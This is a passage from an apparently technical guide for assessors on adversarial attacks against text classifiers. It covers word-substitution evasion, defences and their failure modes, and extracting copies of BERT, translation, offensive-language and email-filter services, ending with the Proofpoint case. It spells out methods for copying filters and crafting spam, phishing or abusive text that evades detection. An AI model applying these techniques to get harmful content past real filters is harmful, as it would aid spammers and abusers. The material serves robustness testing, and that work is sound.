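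Some attackers also need their text to sound natural. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that fake news and phishing emails have to persuade a person after getting past the filter, and strange vocabulary can expose them. Before the test, the assessor should write down what the text has to achieve and base the raters' questions on that goal.

### How similarity scores fail

Having people check every candidate text would be slow and expensive, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes, so attacks use automatic scores instead. A common score uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns each text into a vector. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors for the original and candidate texts, which is 1 when they point the same way.

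A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that two texts have the same meaning. Of the four attacks that Hauser and colleagues studied, BAE had the highest similarity threshold, 0.936, but the fewest valid substitutions. Its replacement words fit the context but can reverse the meaning, and changing one word has little effect on the vector of a long text.

Software can apply the score in a way that barely restricts the attack. The version of TextFooler that Hauser and colleagues ran let the text drift, because it compared each new version with the previous one. When they compared every version with the original instead, the attack's success rate fell a long way:

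| TextFooler's sentence check | News topics | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Compared with the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Compared with the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |

Similarity thresholds are also easy to misread. TextFooler's official threshold is 0.841 on a scale based on the angle, which is equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.878. If a report gives only "similarity of at least 0.84", readers can't tell whether it refers to the angular scale or the cosine.

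No threshold separates good substitutions from bad ones. Morris and colleagues' strict limits keep out most bad substitutions, but Hauser and colleagues found that these limits also exclude some that people accept. With a word limit of 0.8 and a sentence limit of 0.90, TextFooler succeeded on only 7.5% of the same news items. A client could therefore receive any figure from 7.5% to 88.8% for the same search on the same model.

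Grammar checkers have similar problems. One flagged errors in 17.7% of Dyrmishi and colleagues' adversarial texts, while people who compared the texts with the originals said 40.6% contained new errors. The encoder is also a neural network, so a search that tries hundreds of candidates will tend to find ones it scores wrongly. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) examines this weakness in the checks.

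Automatic scores are still useful for discarding obvious failures. People should then read a random sample of the successful texts, or all of them if there are few.

### Training on attacked texts

Adversarial training teaches a model the correct labels of attacked texts. In its ideal form, it chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss on the worst permitted version of each text:

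$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(x', y; \theta)\right]$$

Here $A(x)$ is the set of permitted versions of the text $x$, $y$ is its correct label, and $L$ is the loss. Searching for the worst version of every text takes too long, so developers may instead add texts from an existing attack to the training data, or shift the word vectors in the direction that raises the loss most.

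Studies disagree on whether adding attacked texts to the training data makes a model more robust. Alzantot and colleagues found that it gave no robustness against their genetic attack. Morris and colleagues found no significant change with texts from TextFooler, whereas Jin and colleagues had reported a gain. Li, Xu and colleagues also found a gain, as the table shows. Their own method, FreeLB++, shifts word vectors without the usual limit on the size of the shift. RanMASK, another defence, hides random words from the model and averages the resulting scores.

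| BERT on news topics | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| Attacked texts added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% |

FreeLB++ is clearly the best defence against TextFooler, but RanMASK is better against BERT-Attack. A client who saw results for only one of these attacks might choose the wrong defence for the attackers they face. The results are from 2021 and concern BERT, so they don't show how defences rank for current language models.

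A faster approach is to replace words in the training texts with random neighbours, which doesn't require running an attack. When Hauser and colleagues did this, TextFooler's success rate on Yelp reviews fell from 90.5% to 29.8%. Training took about 9 hours. Adding 179,335 TextFooler texts instead took about 57 hours, and the attack's success rate was 95.1%.

A defence also looks stronger if it trains on the attacker's list of synonyms. SAFER, a defence that averages the model's answers over copies of a text with randomly substituted synonyms, was 46.6% accurate under the TextFooler attack when it used the same list as the attack and 31.8% accurate when it used a different one. A real attacker can choose any list, so Li, Xu and colleagues recommend using separate lists for the defence and the attack in tests.

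### Cleaning and detecting suspicious texts

Input cleaning changes a text before the model reads it, for example by correcting spelling or converting look-alike characters. Hauser and colleagues' cleaning step makes eight copies of the text, replaces 40% of the words in each, apart from stop words, with random neighbours, and adds up the model's scores for the copies. An adversarial text often depends on a few exact words, so random replacements tend to undo the attack. Together with the training on random neighbours, this step cut TextFooler's success rate on news items from 85.0% to 3.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered text by less than one percentage point.

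However, the attack had found those texts by querying the model without the cleaning step, and Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that a real black-box attacker would query the whole system. Li, Xu and colleagues ran TextFooler against a system defended by SAFER, which also averages over random substitutions, and the attack succeeded on 66.1% of news items. The two defences differ in their training and word lists, so the gap can't be attributed to the test method alone. The gap still shows that the 3.9% figure is a poor guide to how often an attacker who can see the cleaned system's answers would succeed.

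A detector leaves the text as it is and raises an alarm. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use ELECTRA, a public language model that learned to spot words which another model had swapped into a sentence. Their detector works in four steps:

1. ELECTRA gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It queries the target model with the original text and with the masked text.
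4. It raises an alarm if the squared change in the confidence of the original prediction exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the target model changed its label for a news item from "Sci/Tech" to "World" with 54% confidence. After masking, the model gave "Sci/Tech" 96%, which leaves at most 4% for "World". The squared change in confidence for "World" is therefore at least $0.50^2 = 0.25$, well above the threshold.

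On three datasets and four attacks, RTD-Guard caught between 96.3% and 100% of adversarial texts at a false alarm rate of 10%. That many false alarms would be a problem for a busy service. If 100 of 100,000 messages were adversarial, the detector would raise about 98 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on texts from ready-made word-substitution attacks that were not designed to evade it. An attacker who knows about the detector could run ELECTRA on their own machine and discard any substitute it flags, without querying the service. They could also spread the attack over more than five words, so that masking does not change the prediction. An assessor should try both and count an attack as successful only if the model mislabels the text and the detector does not flag it.

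### Certificates from a random vote

A certificate guarantees that no attack within stated limits can change a decision, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Randomized smoothing can provide one without access to the model's weights. In its simplest form for text, the system makes many copies of a text of $n$ words, keeps $s$ randomly chosen words in each copy and masks the rest. The model labels every copy, and the system returns the most common label.

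An attacker who replaces $d$ words can influence only the copies that keep at least one of them. The expected share of such copies is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \bigg/ \binom{n}{s},$$

and no label's share of the vote can change by more than $\Delta$. With two labels, the decision is safe as long as the winner's share minus $\Delta$ stays above one half.

Take a 20-word message with four words kept in each copy, and suppose "spam" wins at least 90% of the vote:

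| Words replaced | $\Delta$ | Lowest possible share for "spam" | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.53 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.39 | No |

The certificate covers replacing any two words with any others. If the system kept 12 words per copy instead, a single replacement could affect 60% of the copies and there would be no certificate. Masking more words therefore strengthens the guarantee but gives the model less to read. RanMASK hides 90% of the words in its news test and loses almost 3 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered text. The system must estimate the vote from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

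*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to large language models. It first has a language model shorten the text to its most important words. It then replaces masked words with synonyms, groups the copies by meaning and counts votes only from the largest group. The bound becomes $\gamma\Delta$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and represents how stable the meaning is after the replacements. A lower $\gamma$ produces a larger certificate, so a client needs to know how the tester set $\gamma$.

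These additions complicate the guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate it for the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full message, and one edit might change which words are kept. The simple argument also works only if a replaced word has no influence on copies that hide it. If the system fills the gap with a synonym of the hidden word, the attacker's choice of word can still affect the copy.

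According to Li, Xu and colleagues, SAFER's certificate assumes that the defender knows the attacker's synonym list, so it does not cover words outside that list. Neither SAFER's certificate nor the simple one above covers sentences rewritten by adding or removing words.

A certificate also guarantees only that the decision will stay the same, not that it is correct. An assessor who sends masked copies of a message through a client's API can certify the decision made by a vote across those copies, but the certificate doesn't apply to the ordinary service, which labels each message once.

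### Why a defence needs its own attack

A defence can stop an attack by hiding the information that guides its search, even if many adversarial texts remain. SAFER can combine the answers for its copies by averaging the model's raw scores or by counting votes. Under TextFooler, its accuracy on news items was 31.8% with averaged scores and 78.6% with votes. Li, Xu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the attack. When nearly every copy votes for the same label, replacing one word rarely changes the count, so TextFooler stops trying to replace that word. The researchers had no effective attack on voting systems to test with. A label-only attack would be a fairer test.

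Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced the same effect without changing a single decision. A classifier computes a raw score $l_c$ for each label $c$ and converts these scores into probabilities:

$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Lowering it pushes the highest-scoring label's probability towards 1 but does not change which label that is. Suppose the raw scores for "negative" and "positive" are 2 and 0, and deleting a word changes them to 1.5 and 0. At $T = 1$, the probability of "negative" falls from 0.88 to 0.82, so the attacker learns that the word matters. At $T = 0.05$, both probabilities round to 1.00 and the word looks irrelevant.

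Raina and colleagues tested this on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained to classify short film reviews. The table also includes a model trained with DDi-AT, a published adversarial training method that made it overconfident as a side effect.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under ordinary TextFooler | After the attacker resets the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89.0% | 17.8% | – |
| Same model, lower temperature | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
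| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |

To reset the temperature, the attacker collects the model's raw scores for some ordinary labelled texts and chooses the $T$ that makes the model's probabilities best fit the correct labels. The attacker then runs TextFooler on the rescaled scores and sends the finished texts to the unmodified model. The apparent gain vanished for the first defended model and almost vanished for DDi-AT, whose developers may have believed it was real.

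This method needs precise scores. If a service rounds its probabilities to 1.00, the attacker can't recover the lost detail and has to use a label-only attack or a surrogate. Texts built on the undefended model lowered DDi-AT's accuracy, but Raina and colleagues found that they worked less well than resetting the temperature.

Some gains remain under this kind of test. When Raina and colleagues trained the model at a very high temperature, its accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8% even after resetting, compared with 18.8% for a similar model trained at the normal temperature. This improvement is much smaller than the one in the table.

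Assessors should therefore ask how a defence works, identify the information it hides or the texts it blocks, and change the attack accordingly. If they can't find out how it works, they can still look for warning signs, such as confidence close to 100% on almost every text or a label-only attack that succeeds more often than a score-based one. If they run only standard attacks, they should report that the defended system resisted those attacks, and leave open whether it would resist an attack designed for its defence.

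### Average and worst-case robustness

Even a well-designed attack measures only average robustness across the test texts, while a real attacker can pick the easiest ones. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, looked for weak points that don't show up in averages. They worked with image classifiers and had full access to the training process.

The researchers selected 1% of the training images as canaries, favouring ones near the border between two labels, and gave each the wrong label that a reference model rated most likely. After training a model with a defence, they kept the canaries for which it had learned the wrong label. They then searched for a small change to each of these images that would make the model predict the original label.

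With standard adversarial training, an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.8% of the images that the model had classified correctly. With the same limit on the change to each pixel, the search restored the original label of 91.1% of the learned canaries. At half that limit, it restored 61.1%. Two other training methods had almost the same accuracy under attack as the first, but their canary rates were 88.6% and 64.3%, a difference that could not be seen from accuracy under attack alone.

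The canaries were difficult images with deliberately wrong labels, and it may be easier to push a model back to the right answer than away from it. The 91.1% is therefore not an estimate of how often an attacker would succeed on real images. The canaries show that a model can be much less robust on some images than it is on average, but not how common such images are in ordinary use.

The same was true of certificates. For a model with randomized smoothing, the certificate covered an average change of 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. Jung and Szyller did not break any certificate, but the canaries had far less protection.

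An assessor who can only query a text model can break the results down by type of text and report how few edits the easiest texts needed, even though they can't plant canaries in its training data. Suppose the 270 accepted flips in the worked example included every parcel-delivery scam and no other messages. The attack success rate would still be 30%, but a spammer who sent parcel scams would succeed every time. Even if the weakness were spread evenly, a spammer with 12 drafts, each with an independent 30% chance, would get at least one through with probability $1 - 0.7^{12}$, or about 99%.

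## Copying a text classifier and attacking it with the copy

A spammer can copy a spam filter by sending it texts and training their own model on its answers. They can then test drafts on the copy to work out which ones are likely to get through before sending any of them.

### The extraction loop

Suppose the target is a comment filter that returns "abusive" or "acceptable", and the attacker has collected 50,000 public comments. Copying the filter takes five steps:

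1. **Choose texts.** The attacker picks 2,000 comments for training and another 500 at random for testing.
2. **Collect the answers.** They send all 2,500 comments to the filter and record the label or score for each.
3. **Train the copy.** They take a public pretrained language model, such as BERT, and adjust its weights until it reproduces the filter's answers to the 2,000 training comments as closely as possible.
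4. **Measure agreement.** They run the copy on the 500 test comments and count how often it gives the same label as the filter.
5. **Choose the next texts.** They look for comments that should teach the copy most, such as those it is least certain about, send them to the filter and train again.

The attacker repeats the loop until the query budget runs out or agreement stops rising. If $f$ is the target and $g_\theta$ is the copy with weights $\theta$, training on $m$ texts minimises

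$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(g_\theta(x_i),\, f(x_i)\big),$$

where the loss $L$ grows as the two answers diverge. This is ordinary training with the target's answers in place of human labels, so the copy learns the target's mistakes along with its correct decisions.

The test comments use a fifth of the queries, but without them the attacker can't tell a good copy from one that has only memorised its training texts. With 500 random comments and 90% agreement, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. The attacker also has to keep the test comments separate from those chosen in step 5, because a test set full of borderline comments would make the copy look worse than it is in ordinary use.

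### Accuracy and fidelity

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separated two goals that earlier work had often run together. A thief who wants a free replacement for the service cares about *accuracy*, or agreement with the correct label $y$. An attacker preparing another attack cares about *fidelity*, or agreement with the target:

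$$\text{accuracy} = P\big[g(x) = y\big], \qquad \text{fidelity} = P\big[g(x) = f(x)\big]$$

In a hypothetical example, two models are copies of a comment filter that is right on 900 of 1,000 comments. Because there are only two labels, any two of these models agree on a comment when both are right or both are wrong.

| | Both right | Only target right | Only copy right | Both wrong | Accuracy | Fidelity |
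|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 870 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 88% | 96% |
| Copy B | 860 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 94% | 88% |

Copy B would make the better product because it is more accurate than the filter. Copy A is more useful for evasion because it repeats 90 of the filter's 100 errors, while copy B repeats only 20. Jagielski and colleagues also define a stricter goal, a copy that matches the target on every input. They pursue it by recovering the weights directly instead of by training.

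Training alone rarely gives perfect fidelity, because the result depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with a classifier for images of clothing. They gave the attacker the target's exact training images and settings, and the copies still agreed with the target on only about 93% of test images. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites 93.4% as the maximum that such an attacker reached. That maximum applies to one task and one kind of network. On photographs of house numbers, Jagielski and colleagues' copies reached 97.6%.

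Fidelity also depends on which inputs the tester uses. Copies of the clothing classifier agreed with the target on only 65% to 74% of images altered to fool the target. An attacker who wants to evade a filter works with altered inputs, so agreement on ordinary inputs can make a copy look more useful than it is.

### Copying BERT with meaningless text

An attacker may not need real sentences. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, used two kinds of query to copy four models built on BERT. One was a string of random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary, such as "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance". The other used Wikipedia sentences or paragraphs unrelated to the target's task. They sent all the queries in one batch, without step 5 of the loop.

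The four tasks were judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive, judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, and finding the answer to a question within a paragraph. For the last task, the table gives F1 scores, which measure how much the words of two answers overlap. The costs are estimates based on Google's prices at the time.

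| Task and target's score | Queries and cost | Texts sent | Copy's score | Agreement with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 93.1% | 67,349, $62 | Random words | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| | | Wikipedia | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| | | Wikipedia, labels only | 91.3% | 94.2% |
| Sentence pairs, 85.8% | 392,702, $388 | Random words | 76.3% | 80.4% |
| | | Wikipedia | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| | | Wikipedia, labels only | 77.1% | 80.9% |
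| Yes-or-no questions, 76.1% | 9,427, $5 | Wikipedia | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| | | Wikipedia, labels only | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| | 471,350, $516 | Wikipedia | 72.7% | 84.7% |
| Finding answers, 90.6 F1 | 87,599, $115 | Random words | 79.1 F1 | 78.1 F1 |
| | | Wikipedia | 86.1 F1 | 86.6 F1 |

High agreement on an easy task says little about whether the copy has learned the target's errors, since two good models agree on most texts anyway. With two labels, the published figures are enough to work out how often both models are wrong:

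$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \frac{\text{fidelity} + 1 - \text{accuracy}_{\text{target}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{copy}}}{2}$$

For film reviews and Wikipedia queries, this gives $(0.949 + 1 - 0.931 - 0.914)/2 = 5.2\%$. The target is wrong on 6.9% of the sentences, so the copy repeats about three quarters of the target's errors. Some of these are probably errors that any similar model would make.

Random words work because the attacker starts from a pretrained model that already represents language well and only has to learn the task. Krishna and colleagues tried to copy the answer-finding model with a network that lacked such pretraining. This copy scored 79.5 F1 when trained on the target's answers to real questions, but only 58.9 when trained on its answers to Wikipedia queries. A BERT copy trained on Wikipedia queries scored 86.1.

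The target's answers to meaningless text are partly arbitrary. Krishna and colleagues trained five versions of the answer-finding model that differed only in their random seed. The versions agreed with one another at 90.4 F1 on real questions, 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. The copies had the same problem. The one trained on random words agreed with its target at 78.1 F1 on real questions but only 50.5 on new random-word queries.

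### Choosing the texts to send

Texts close to the target's subject usually produce a better copy from the same number of queries. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, copied BERT classifiers by querying them with news articles and with Amazon reviews. In the table, "1×" means as many queries as the target had training texts (112,000 for news topics and 7,098 for blog topics).

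| Texts sent | Queries | Copy's accuracy on news topics (target 94.5%) | Copy's accuracy on blog topics (target 97.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own training texts | – | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| News articles | 0.1× | 89.1% | 18.0% |
| | 1× | 90.5% | 83.1% |
| | 5× | 92.3% | 87.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 0.1× | 86.6% | 36.8% |
| | 1× | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| | 5× | 91.3% | 92.8% |

About 11,200 news articles produced a slightly better copy of the news-topic classifier than 112,000 reviews did. About 710 queries using texts on other subjects were far too few to learn the blog classifier's ten topics, but ten times as many queries, at an estimated cost of $7.10, gave a copy with over 80% accuracy. A test that stopped at 710 queries would therefore wrongly suggest that the classifier resists copying.

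These results don't show how closely the copies match their targets, because He and colleagues report accuracy but not fidelity. A copy that is 90.5% accurate could agree with a 94.5% accurate target on anywhere from 85% to 96% of texts.

The attacker also needs texts that produce a useful mix of answers. In Krishna and colleagues' sentence-pair task, pairing unrelated Wikipedia sentences gave a copy with only 52.0% accuracy, because the target almost never answered that one sentence followed from the other. Pairing each sentence with a version of itself that had three words changed gave a better mix and raised accuracy to about 76%. Encyclopedia text would probably cause the same problem for someone copying a spam filter, because the filter would label most of it legitimate.

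Choosing texts actively is harder than sending a random sample. A common method, uncertainty sampling, selects the texts for which the copy's top two labels have nearly equal scores, since the target's answers to those texts should help most. Another method trains several copies and selects the texts on which they disagree. According to Krishna and colleagues, earlier researchers had copied small text classifiers by actively selecting queries from Wikipedia text. Krishna and colleagues had only limited success in their own early attempts to generate informative queries against BERT with HotFlip.

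For meaningless text, the opposite rule may even work better. When Krishna and colleagues trained copies only on queries for which the five versions of the target agreed, the copies were better than those trained on random selections of the same size, and the queries with the least agreement produced the worst copies. If the target's answer depends on its random seed, the copy learns more noise than useful information. An attacker can't compare five versions of the target but could compare several of their own copies, which Krishna and colleagues suggested but did not test.

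Random words are also easy for an operator to spot. Krishna and colleagues trained a detector on Wikipedia-based queries for the sentence-pair task. It distinguished real queries from random-word ones with 99.1% accuracy and from real text with its words shuffled with 87.4% accuracy. The service could return random answers to suspicious queries, which would ruin a copy trained on those answers. An assessor whose random-word attack fails should therefore repeat it with ordinary comments or emails before reporting that the service resists copying.

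### Hiding the scores

Returning labels without scores lowered the copies' accuracy by less than one percentage point in Krishna and colleagues' tests, and they concluded that hiding the scores is not a viable defence against copying. Tens of thousands of labels are enough to train a copy that approximates the target's decision boundaries.

Adding noise to the scores works no better unless there is enough noise to ruin the service. When He and colleagues added enough to cut the news classifier's own accuracy from 94.5% to 76.4%, the copy still reached 89.0%, probably because random errors tend to cancel out over 112,000 training texts. The copy's fidelity to the noisy service can't exceed 87.4%, since their accuracies differ by 12.6 percentage points. An assessor who measured only fidelity would conclude that the defence had worked, even though the copy is more accurate than the service.

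Some operators accept that they can't prevent copying and try to recognise a copy afterwards. Krishna and colleagues deliberately returned wrong answers to 0.1% of queries. A copy of a sentence-pair classifier trained on these answers repeated 52.8% of the wrong answers, compared with 2.8% for a copy trained without them. This type of watermark can help prove theft if the operator can query the copy, but it doesn't help against a spammer who keeps the copy private.

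### What the attacker could train without the target

A copy's accuracy, like the 74% match in AIShield's report, means little without a baseline for how well the attacker could do without the target. On the yes-or-no questions, always giving the most common label is right 62.1% of the time. The copy that Krishna and colleagues trained on about 940 queries had the same accuracy, and the copy trained on 9,427 queries did only 4.7 percentage points better.

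A stronger baseline is a model trained on labelled data from elsewhere. Krishna and colleagues also report results that appear to come from training the target on only part of its real data. For sentence pairs, a tenth of that data gave 81.9% accuracy, while the best copy in the same comparison reached 79.7% after nearly two million Wikipedia queries. For film reviews, a tenth of the data gave 90.4%, one point below the copy made with ten times as many queries. Anyone with a modest set of correctly labelled examples would gain little or no accuracy from these attacks.

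The same comparison works for fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. A network trained on public images and labels, without the target's outputs, reached 85.0% fidelity on a lenient measure that considers the five most likely labels. Training the same network on the target's outputs for those images raised fidelity to 86.4%. If a report gave only the second figure, readers would credit the attack with 85 points that the attacker could have reached without querying the target.

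Public data is a weaker baseline when the operator's rules are unusual. A moderation service may apply a private definition of abuse that no public dataset follows, so its answers would be more useful to an attacker. An assessor should train a model on the best public data available, then report its accuracy and its agreement with the target alongside the copy's. The difference in agreement is the clearest measure of how much the copy gained from the service's answers.

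### From the copy to the target

Once the copy exists, the attacker can run any attack on it without querying the target. They can try thousands of substitutions, read the copy's scores even if the service hides the target's, and calculate gradients as HotFlip does. They then send only the finished texts to the target. These texts are likely to fool the target too if the copy has the same weaknesses.

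Copying the classifier first saves queries only if the attacker wants many adversarial texts. TextFooler averaged 357 queries per news item against BERT and succeeded on about 87% of the items that BERT had classified correctly, so each success took roughly 410 queries. He and colleagues used 112,000 queries to build a copy of a news classifier. Their best attack on the copy then transferred to the original 47.5% of the time, or about one success for every two texts sent. On these figures, the copy would save queries overall after about 270 successes. The comparison is rough because the attacks use different edits. Using a copy also lets the attacker search without sending the operator the hundreds of nearly identical versions that a direct search produces.

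The best attack in He et al. uses the copy's gradients to find the most influential words, then puts typos in them. The table shows how well it worked with copies trained on scores and with copies trained only on labels. Each copy used as many queries as the target had training texts.

| Target | Copy's accuracy, with scores | Copy's accuracy, labels only | Transfer, with scores | Transfer, labels only |
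|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 85.3% | 84.6% | 48.6% | 40.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 94.1% | 93.7% | 35.5% | 21.6% |
| News topics | 90.5% | 90.0% | 47.5% | 33.0% |
| Blog topics | 88.2% | 85.6% | 64.9% | 51.4% |

Hiding the scores barely changed the accuracy of most copies, as Krishna and colleagues had found, but it reduced transfer by 8 to 15 percentage points. The scores may help a copy reproduce the target's weaknesses, even when the labels alone are enough to learn the task. An operator who fears evasion more than theft therefore has some reason to hide the scores.

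Accuracy was an equally poor guide to transfer when the copy and target had different designs. A copy built on the smaller version of BERT was 90.5% accurate when the target used the same version, and 89.7% accurate when the target was RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT. Transfer fell much more, from 47.5% to 27.7%. An assessor who doesn't know the target's design should build copies from several pretrained models, since a single poorly matched copy could make the target look safer than it is.

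These rates are hard to interpret. He and colleagues define transfer as the share of adversarial texts that the target misclassifies, but they do not say whether they first removed texts that it already got wrong. The Trustpilot classifier misclassifies 14.5% of unchanged reviews, so part of its 48.6% transfer rate may be ordinary error. He and colleagues also report no human check of whether the original labels were still correct for the misspelled texts.

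The experiments also don't show how much the copy contributed. He and colleagues compared their gradient-based attack with DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler, which transferred to the news classifier 16% to 26% of the time. They credit the copy with their attack's higher transfer rate, but they appear to have used copies of the target to generate the texts for all four attacks. If so, the comparison shows the value of using gradients. To measure the value of copying, they would have needed to run the same attack on a surrogate trained without the target's answers.

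### Translation services

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) made that comparison for machine translation in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*. They used about 4.5 million English sentences to train copies of the English–German services of Google, Bing and Systran, which returned translations without scores. On BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation, every copy scored within 0.6 points of its target on news text and within 0.9 on transcripts of talks.

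Wallace and colleagues estimated that the data could cost as little as $10. Krishna and colleagues had estimated that a million translation queries of 100 characters each would cost $2,000. At that rate, 4.5 million would cost about $9,000. Free allowances, multiple accounts and automated use of public web pages can all lower the price, so a cost estimate means little without a description of how the attacker gets access.

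Wallace and colleagues built adversarial sentences by using the copies' gradients to find word replacements that would turn a chosen word in the translation into its opposite. The attack succeeded against the copies on 77% to 88% of sentences. Of these successes, 22% transferred to Google, 12% to Bing and 23% to Systran. In one example, changing "100°F" to "102°F" made Google's German translation give the temperature as 22°C, which is about 72°F.

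Adversarial sentences built on a translation model trained on public data, without any of Google's answers, transferred to Google's translation system 8.8% of the time. Wallace and colleagues describe this as about half the rate for sentences built on their copy of that system. In a laboratory test, a different attack transferred 38% of the time from a copy to its target, and 11.5% of the time between two models trained separately on different halves of a dataset. Copying made transfer two to three times as likely, but some attacks would have worked without it.

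An attacker can also use a copy to search for a phrase that works on almost any input. Wallace and colleagues found one that made Bing leave out the phrase and the text after it in 76 of 100 test sentences. The attacker can reuse such a phrase without another search, so it could quickly justify the effort of making the copy.

### Offensive-language classifiers

An attacker may not need a copy if a similar model is available. Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, used ready-made classifiers as surrogates for one another and for Perspective API. Their attack ranks and replaces words much as TextFooler does, with up to 20 candidates for each word, but uses the surrogate's scores. The candidates came from word vectors adjusted on 8.5 million deleted tweets that existing classifiers had not flagged. The researchers expected many of these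 tweets to be offensive posts written to avoid detection, and the candidates did include altered spellings such as "shxt".

Perspective originally detected 97% of one set of offensive tweets. Attacks built on three different surrogates reduced this to between 47% and 58%. On a second set, detection fell from 68% to between 37% and 45%. The most effective surrogate in both cases was a BERT model trained on offensive tweets. The attacker never used Perspective's answers to guide these edits, so monitoring only for unusual query patterns would not have revealed the attacks.

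Three raters compared 50 of the altered tweets with the originals. By majority vote, 62% kept their meaning, 34% partly kept it and the rest did not. The strongest attack on the first set made Perspective miss about 52% of the tweets it had correctly detected before. If the raters' percentages also hold for the tweets that fooled Perspective, the attack's success rate is about 32% counting only tweets that kept their meaning, and about 49% counting partial matches too. The researchers did not ask the raters whether the altered tweets were still offensive.

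On the second set, removing all the spaces from a tweet and adding the word "love" lowered Perspective's detection by 38 percentage points, compared with at most 34 for the surrogate-based attacks. The resulting text is harder to read, and an operator can counter the trick by splitting the words again before classification. An assessor should still try simple edits like this before using thousands of queries to build a copy.

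### The Proofpoint email filter

In 2019, Will Pearce and Nick Landers combined copying and evasion against a commercial product, Proofpoint's email filter. MITRE ATLAS lists the case as an exercise by researchers at the security company Silent Break Security. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), the code that accompanied their talk at the DerbyCon security conference, includes the scores they collected and a program to train the copy.

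Outsiders could get the scores in the email headers through bounce messages. According to Proofpoint, this happened when a company had not set up the filter to reject mail for non-existent addresses, so the company's own mail server received the mail and sent it back. A sender could therefore send any text to an invented address and receive a score for it, without having an account or breaking into a system.

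The headers contained several scores. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a third-party copy of MITRE's record, the attack went as follows:

1. The researchers collected emails together with their scores.
2. They checked how the scores correlated with one another and chose one named "mlxlogscore" as the value for the copy to predict. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer mail.
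3. They trained a small neural network on the words in each email, ignoring their order.
4. They searched the copy for words with a strong effect. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" went with good scores, while "software", "99" and "unsub" went with bad ones.
5. They used these findings to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter.

The last two steps closely resemble Lowd and Meek's good word attack, except that the researchers used their own copy to look for the words. A word like "tyson" may reflect the emails in their collection more than legitimate mail in general. An attacker can use the copy to find candidate words but has to test them on the real filter to confirm that they work.

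The accounts disagree about what a better score achieved. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, states that the filter marked an email as spam if its overall score was too low. However, Proofpoint says that the interim value, mlxlogscore, did not directly decide what the product blocked. The National Vulnerability Database's official notice, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), mentions delivering malicious emails only as the attacker's goal and does not say how many were delivered. Neither the notice nor Proofpoint's response reports how closely the copy matched the filter, so the case shows that the exposed scores were useful to an attacker but not how often the attack got mail through.

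Proofpoint also argued that this kind of copying, which relies on a batch of collected scores, would not work on its second engine because that engine updated its scoring in real time. An attacker could retrain the copy as the filter changed, but would need a continuing supply of new scores. Proofpoint added that the copied engine played no part in detecting viruses or other malware.

Proofpoint recommended that customers make the filter reject mail for non-existent addresses, which would stop the bounces. Customers could also remove the score header, which the company said would not make the filter less effective. Neither change alters the model, so a copy made earlier would remain useful until the filter's scoring had changed too much for the copy to predict it. To test the fix, an assessor should send mail to invented addresses and inspect whatever comes back, then measure how closely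 an old copy's scores match current scores supplied by the customer. They should also use the copy to help write harmless test messages, send these to a real mailbox and count how many arrive.

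## Recovering parameters from a model's outputs

A copy trained on a model's answers behaves like the original but has different weights. For some models, an attacker can instead calculate the original weights. To do this, they need to know the formula that turns a text's features into a score, be able to work out the features of the texts they send, and receive scores precise enough to solve for the weights.

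### Solving for the weights of a linear classifier

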